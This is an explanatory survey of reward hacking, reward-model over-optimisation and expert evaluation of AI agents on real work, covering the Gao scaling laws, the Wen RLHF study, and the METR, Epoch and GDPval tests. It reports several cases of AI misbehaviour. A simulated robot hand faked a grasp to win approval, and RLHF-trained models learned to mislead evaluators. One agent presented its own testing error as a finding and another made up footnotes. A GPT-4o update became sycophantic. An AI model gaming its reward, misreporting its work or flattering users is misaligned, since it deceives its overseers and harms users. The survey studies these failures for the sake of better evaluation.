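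They acknowledge that their definition is very strict. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn it a low dishwashing score and a high true reward. This makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though failing to discover such a policy does no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which hacking occurs only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that rewards repaired by its method aren't hackable in this looser sense. This guarantee is useful but modest, since a policy can satisfy it without improving.

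### Tasks that no reward for single moments can express

Even a designer who knows exactly what they want can't specify some tasks with a Markov reward. In the simplest example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and current move can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

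A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. Its task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for the two buttons in one room, and y_L and y_R the rewards in the other. The acceptable policies earn x_L + y_R and x_R + y_L per round trip, and the unacceptable ones earn x_L + y_L and x_R + y_R. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies are both optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this.

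Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in environments with a few states and actions, and in nearly all their settings, no reward could express some of the tasks. Their results assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and a reward that does not depend on the past. Relaxing the last assumption by giving the agent a record of its earlier moves makes the grid task easy to reward.

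Judgement has an advantage here, because someone who watches a whole episode can easily see whether the agent kept to one direction. But a reward model can lose that advantage. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used on simulated robots scored each moment of a clip separately and added up the scores, so it could not have represented the two-button task unless the observations showed which button the agent had pressed earlier.

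### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Judgement also introduces mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be holding the object. The evaluators approved, and training strengthened the behaviour.

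The reward model may have predicted the verdicts perfectly in this case, but the verdicts were wrong because the picture didn't show depth. Training on human judgement can therefore fail because the reward model differs from the evaluators or because the evaluators' verdicts differ from what they would want if they knew everything relevant. More verdicts help reduce the reward model's errors, but if every evaluator sees the same misleading picture, more verdicts only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more accurately.

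### Reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how errors in a reward model grow as a language model is trained against it. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how its true score changed.

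They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the new policy had moved from the starting one by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

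over the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. The starting policy's reward is set to 0.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

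| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The best n is about 43 answers. With 60,000, nearly all the gain is lost, although the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

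Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from training because it started from a higher level, and its true score peaked at about the same distance.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above the mean is then, on average, one point above the mean in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, but only by half as much as the score rises. A fall requires systematic error. For example, if longer answers were better in all of a reward model's training examples, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words no longer help.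 *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges, treating a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. It describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the quality.

The experiment could measure only the gap between the small reward models and the large one, not the gap between human verdicts and what people want, which caused the false grasp. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in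 for the truth.

### Recent work on feedback and AI judges

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

They derived the formula from a simplified model in which an agent uses a list of comparisons to choose among answers of random quality. They then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

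Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by only about 12 percent, constants aside, and doubling the limit reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The rule therefore implies that a developer with more feedback should let the policy move only slightly further. However, the derivation assumes that researchers choose which pairs to compare without knowing their quality. Choosing comparisons as the policy changes might work better.

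Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the mistakes of AI judges during rubric-based training. At intervals, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger judges. With the weaker training judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With the stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weaker judge showed the same rise and fall, peaking after 200 steps and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450.

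The stronger judge could not fix the flaws in the rubrics. About 90 percent of the rubrics' points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 percent depended on accuracy or on leaving things out. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing facts it should mention. This emphasis on inclusion may be why judges without the rubrics preferred the model's answers from before training on 78 percent of the questions.

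Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers may not show whether a policy will exploit it during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports 36 training runs, most of which the researchers had deliberately made easier to exploit. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of them, always on hard tasks, and the judge's accuracy on fixed answers did not predict which runs.

All these studies used written answers. An agent that acts in the world has more ways to mislead a judge because it can change what the judge sees, as the robot hand did. The results therefore give good reason to expect over-optimisation in agents, but the constants measured on text probably don't apply to them.

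### When people approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between human verdicts and the truth. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known correct results. In one, the model answered a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

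After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also became worse at judging:

| Task | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
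| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it. Laziness doesn't explain the result either, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

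The study doesn't show that human approval always has this effect. The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. For programming, the reward came from a program that imitated the evaluators' quick checks, because there were too few human verdicts to train on. The program's verdicts correlated with a person's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's. Still, nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Similar pressure may have contributed to the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

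### Fresh verdicts

One remedy is to keep collecting verdicts as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons between clips at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so human error wasn't the cause. The early clips didn't contain enough of the behaviour that the reward model later had to evaluate.

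The formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. If developers train a new reward model k times at equal distances along the way, the true reward becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single reward model peaks at about 1.4 and falls to zero at a distance of d = 7.4. Two rounds, each with a new reward model, would give a gain of about 2.6 at the same total distance. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up. The result is consistent with the improvement in the second round of tower building in the Playhouse, though that round also had more data.

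Fresh verdicts correct a reward model that has met unfamiliar behaviour, but they would not have exposed the false grasp.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty acted only as early stopping. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

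Stopping early is still valuable if the developer knows when to stop, but the proxy score can't show when because it keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues found a more direct signal in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger judges' scores. It requires no outside judge during training, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

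Penalising a known weakness is less reliable. In the 2024 study of direct methods, a correction for answer length changed how success varied with distance but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, using several of them makes each mistake harder to exploit. Suppose three models give ordinary behaviour scores of 5, 5 and 4, and give some strange new behaviour 12, 2 and 1. The strange behaviour has the higher average, 5 to 4.7, because one model is badly wrong. If behaviours are ranked by their lowest score instead, the ordinary behaviour wins, 4 to 1. However, this more cautious method may also reject a good but unusual solution.

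Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models in most of their experiments. Their single-model version also changed how the program chose clips, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of averaging. Aouad and colleagues cite later studies in which cautious combinations of reward models reduced over-optimisation. None of these methods can remove an error that all the models share, such as approval of the false grasp.

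The same idea takes fewer resources with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising against the same criteria. Within a step, all answers to one question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the rubric worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, and a developer could use both methods.

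### More time and better information

OpenAI fixed the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. This addressed the cause, but it depended on someone noticing that the hand wasn't holding anything.

Training with a better AI judge also helps. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the weaker judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale, as rated by judges without rubrics. Training with the stronger judge still lowered it by 0.95 points.

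The evidence on whether giving people more time would help is indirect. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, groups of people without a time limit had established the correct answers, so careful readers could find them. But those readers had not faced a model trained to win approval, and the study did not try longer limits. A detector that uses the model's internal activity did little better than guessing on mistakes that arose from ordinary training, although it had found deliberately planted faults almost perfectly.

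### How large is the gap in practice?

Theory can't settle how much harm an imperfect reward model will do. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies equally to a reward model whose worst error leaves a cup two centimetres too far away and to one whose worst error spills boiling tea. It shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but not how much worse one policy is than the other or whether training will ever reach the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The scaling formulas give more information about the size of the harm, but researchers have to measure α and β for each reward model and each kind of task.

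That measurement requires access to the true reward. The experiments had an answer key, a set of program tests or a large model standing in for people. A request for a beautiful waterfall has none of these, and the closest substitute is to have people judge a sample of the results with more time and better information. The study by Wen and colleagues suggests that if these people have no more time or information than the original judges, they are likely to approve the same mistakes.

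## Evidence from agents doing real work

Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had three minutes to check an answer about a passage they had never seen. People who judge work in their own job usually have more time and information, and they know why the task matters and what will go wrong if a mistake gets through. Several organisations have therefore given AI agents tasks from people's real work and asked people who know that work to judge the results.

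### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks progress in AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the institute's work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent.

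The tests grew out of a small trial in February. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that Epoch staff had already done, mostly from Ho's own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to do it. An attempt succeeded only if Ho would want to use the result, and all three failed. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. A scripted test that only checked whether the website loaded would have passed it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch, even after giving it about 40 comments. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article into a publishing site and made up the footnotes.

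By October, Epoch had turned this into a regular test (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

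The graders used rubrics that listed what they would expect of a human employee. Some of the faults they found would have been hard to spot without knowing the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up might have found interesting. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

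### Why 82 percent isn't close to a finished job

A score of 82 percent sounds close to success, but Epoch counts a task as done only if the work meets the whole standard. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 20 is

0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or one attempt in fifty. For an even chance of meeting them all, it would need to meet each one about 97 percent of the time. Real faults tend to come in groups, which makes perfect attempts more common than this calculation implies, but it shows how a model can do most things right and still never finish a job to the required standard.

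The remaining criteria may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. If an employee had submitted any result that scored 65 percent, it would have gone back for revision, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake.

On the other hand, the choice of tasks makes the models look worse. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that a model can do is sensible for measuring progress, but it means the finding that no model can do any of the remaining tasks partly reflects how they were chosen. The finding applies only to the part of Epoch's work that is still hard to automate.

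Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI judge with that preference could have made the results look much better, so grading by hand probably mattered.

### The 17-point gap

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time. The 17-point difference between the two models on Epoch's own work therefore needs some explanation.

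Chance could account for part of the 17-point gap. If the November test had 11 tasks, as the October one did, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but another set of tasks could easily have produced a gap of 10 or 25.

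A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee shows this for the previous versions of the two models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164 and set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch's daily work includes programming and data analysis but little advanced mathematics.

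The most likely explanation is that benchmarks mostly contain work that a program can grade, while much of Epoch's work depends on judgement.

Hong and colleagues make a similar point about the October results, in which models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. But this doesn't explain why the two companies' models differ. Their predecessors tied at 65 percent in October, so if the two tests are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a great deal in a month and OpenAI's didn't improve at all.

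The two models rank in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology, but noted that it was weak at software engineering. Both rankings may be right for the work they cover, but an employer would learn more from testing the models on its own tasks than from either ranking.

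### Blind comparison by experts

Ho knew that an AI had written the article, and people testing whether AI can take their jobs may not be neutral judges. OpenAI designed GDPval, a test of professional work published in 2025, to avoid this problem. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks that would take a person four to seven hours on average. AI models and other experts then did the tasks, and a third group of experts compared the results without knowing which ones came from AI.

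The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a comparison took a human grader about an hour. OpenAI reported that two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, while its automated grader agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time. The gap in accuracy is larger than the gap in agreement if we leave draws aside and assume that the experts are equally accurate and make their errors independently. To agree 71 percent of the time, each expert would have to be right about 82 percent of the time. The automated grader would have to be right about 75 percent of the time to agree with such an expert 66 percent of the time. Some of the experts' disagreements must also be differences of taste, which no grader could settle.

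Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched the experts on GDPval soon after the test came out, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Ho attributes this gap to benchmark tasks having to be tidy enough to run quickly and often, whereas real work is full of unclear aims and missing information. Kan and colleagues object that GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy rather than by where advanced AI is likely to matter most.

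The form of the verdict may matter too. As in RoboArena, work can win comparisons without being good enough to use. Ho asked whether the work was usable, which is harder to judge blind because only someone who knows the organisation can tell.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare scripted tests directly with expert judgement, because both can assess the same piece of work. That work is usually a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject.

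METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR then had people look for five kinds of fault: missing core functions, too few new tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other quality problems such as brittle or unreadable code. A submission counted as complete only if it had none of these faults. The agent often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood.

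METR (2026) ran a larger follow-up with outside experts, recruiting four active maintainers of three projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of these problems. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. On average, the share of pull requests they would have merged was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests. They would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed.

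Maintainers can be too strict, as the Playhouse judges were when they failed a row of toppled plants. So METR also had them review the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted, and used the results to adjust the AI's scores. Suppose the maintainers accept 70 of 100 human solutions and 28 of 100 AI solutions. The AI's adjusted rate is then 28/70, or 40 percent. This adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code, which might not be true if AI code has a recognisable style that they dislike.

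The tests missed real errors as well as matters of style. Some of the rejected pull requests had passed the tests but broke other code or failed to do the main job. However, the figures don't show how much of the agents' work would eventually have been useful, because the agents submitted it without any comments from a maintainer, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and another try.

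The models in the study ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and current models are much stronger. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts had been improving more slowly than benchmark scores. If that has continued, the gap is now wider, but the study covers only three projects, which is too few to infer a trend with much confidence.

### OpenAI's 46 percent

OpenAI has far more data on agents at work, because its researchers use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

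These tasks are as real as any in this field of research, since people set them to get their work done. But the researchers who set them did not necessarily judge the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, an AI system called an "agentic classifier" determined whether tasks succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The length of each task was also an estimate.

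If the November figures use the same method, leaving out the excluded tasks could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and that the agent succeeded at 32 of the other 70, or 46 percent. The true rate would be 32 percent if all the uncertain tasks failed and 62 percent if they all succeeded. Failures may be easier to recognise than successes because an error message or an annoyed reply leaves a clear trace. But they may be harder to recognise if researchers give up and close the session.

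The rise since March is also hard to interpret because the mix of tasks changed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates ranging from 79 percent for checking training runs to 25 percent for complex inference code, the software that runs finished models. If an agent did only these two kinds of work and never improved, increasing the share of training-run checks from 20 to 39 percent of its tasks would still raise its overall success rate from 36 to 46 percent. Researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate accordingly, which is good for productivity but makes the success rate a poor measure of ability.

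OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new agents the same sample of tasks, or by randomly assigning each request to an old or new agent. Neither would be difficult with software. Measuring how much time agents save would be harder, because some researchers would have to work without them.

How people use agents is another kind of evidence. OpenAI's researchers used to bring technical problems to colleagues at regular office hours, but one team stopped holding them in 2026 as attendance fell. Posts in a main support channel fell too. This suggests that the agents' answers are useful, since people would presumably go back to asking colleagues if the answers didn't work. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, but the company pays for that, and time spent running agents shows only how active they are. In interviews, researchers still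 complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and that some of the ratings behind this figure came from Claude itself. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

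Some faults appear only after delivery. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Expert readers could check these arguments line by line, but a mistake in an internal research tool may go unnoticed for months after the task is recorded as a success.

### Work that clients had paid for

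Freelance projects come with a record of what a client wanted and what they accepted. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 such projects in 23 fields, for which the original freelancers earned a total of $143,991. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

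That is six projects worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value. The average project paid $600, but the ones Manus completed averaged under $290, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. The agents are more than a year old, so we can infer little about current ones from their low success rate. Weighting tasks by payment is still useful, because a simple count treats a logo and an architectural plan as equal.

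Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, built a similar test from 322 jobs that clients had already accepted. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and sorted them into critical, important, optional and "pitfall". A job that failed any critical criterion counted as incomplete. This rule prevents several minor successes from making up for a fatal mistake, as they can in an average score.

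In both tests, somebody other than the client judged the AI's work. The original clients knew things they had left out of the written brief, and they could have answered questions along the way. Both tests also used only projects that a person had finished successfully, which excludes the vague or impossible requests that an agent would meet in an open market.

### Public leaderboards

Experts are expensive, but members of the public will judge AI models without pay in exchange for free use of them. On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that inspired RoboArena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, called LMArena in 2025 and Arena since January 2026, use a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Each visitor both sets the task and judges the answers, and hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting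 the vote.

One criticism is that visitors reward presentation. Someone who asks a difficult question may not be able to check the answers, and may choose the longer or better formatted one. LMArena's response was to estimate the effect of style separately, using

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B) + β × difference in style),

where the style terms cover length and formatting such as headings and lists. Suppose two models are equally good but A's answers are longer, and the style term comes to 0.3. Voters would then choose A about 57 percent of the time, and the formula would attribute this to length instead of quality. The correction can't tell when a longer answer is better because it contains more that is useful, and it does nothing about a confident tone or flattery.

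A second criticism, made by Singh, Nan and colleagues in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), is that some large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also argued that the large companies received far more of the leaderboard's data and could use it to train models to suit its voters.

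LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures. It also replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find out what people liked, and that published scores came from fresh votes after a model's release. Fresh votes remove the 15 points of luck, but a developer that tried ten different versions and kept the one voters liked best still has an advantage, because choosing this way is a form of optimising for voters' taste. In a separate case in April 2025, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public release. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

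### User ratings and the flattering ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said in its 2 May account of the episode that the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

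A small example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w, the two answers score the same when

0.1 × (1 − w) = 0.4 × w,

which gives w = 0.2. Below that weight, training favours honesty, and above it, flattery. The main reward still prefers the honest answer, but its preference is too slight to outweigh the users' stronger one. This is over-optimisation of a verdict from the very people the system was meant to please.

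Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a random selection of users, and those users seemed to like it. Random assignment meant that the difference wasn't due to who chose the new model or what tasks they brought. But the tests measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them, and a user who has just been praised for a bad plan hasn't had time to find out that it is bad.

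Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then, and it released the update because the ratings and other tests looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when the A/B tests were positive.
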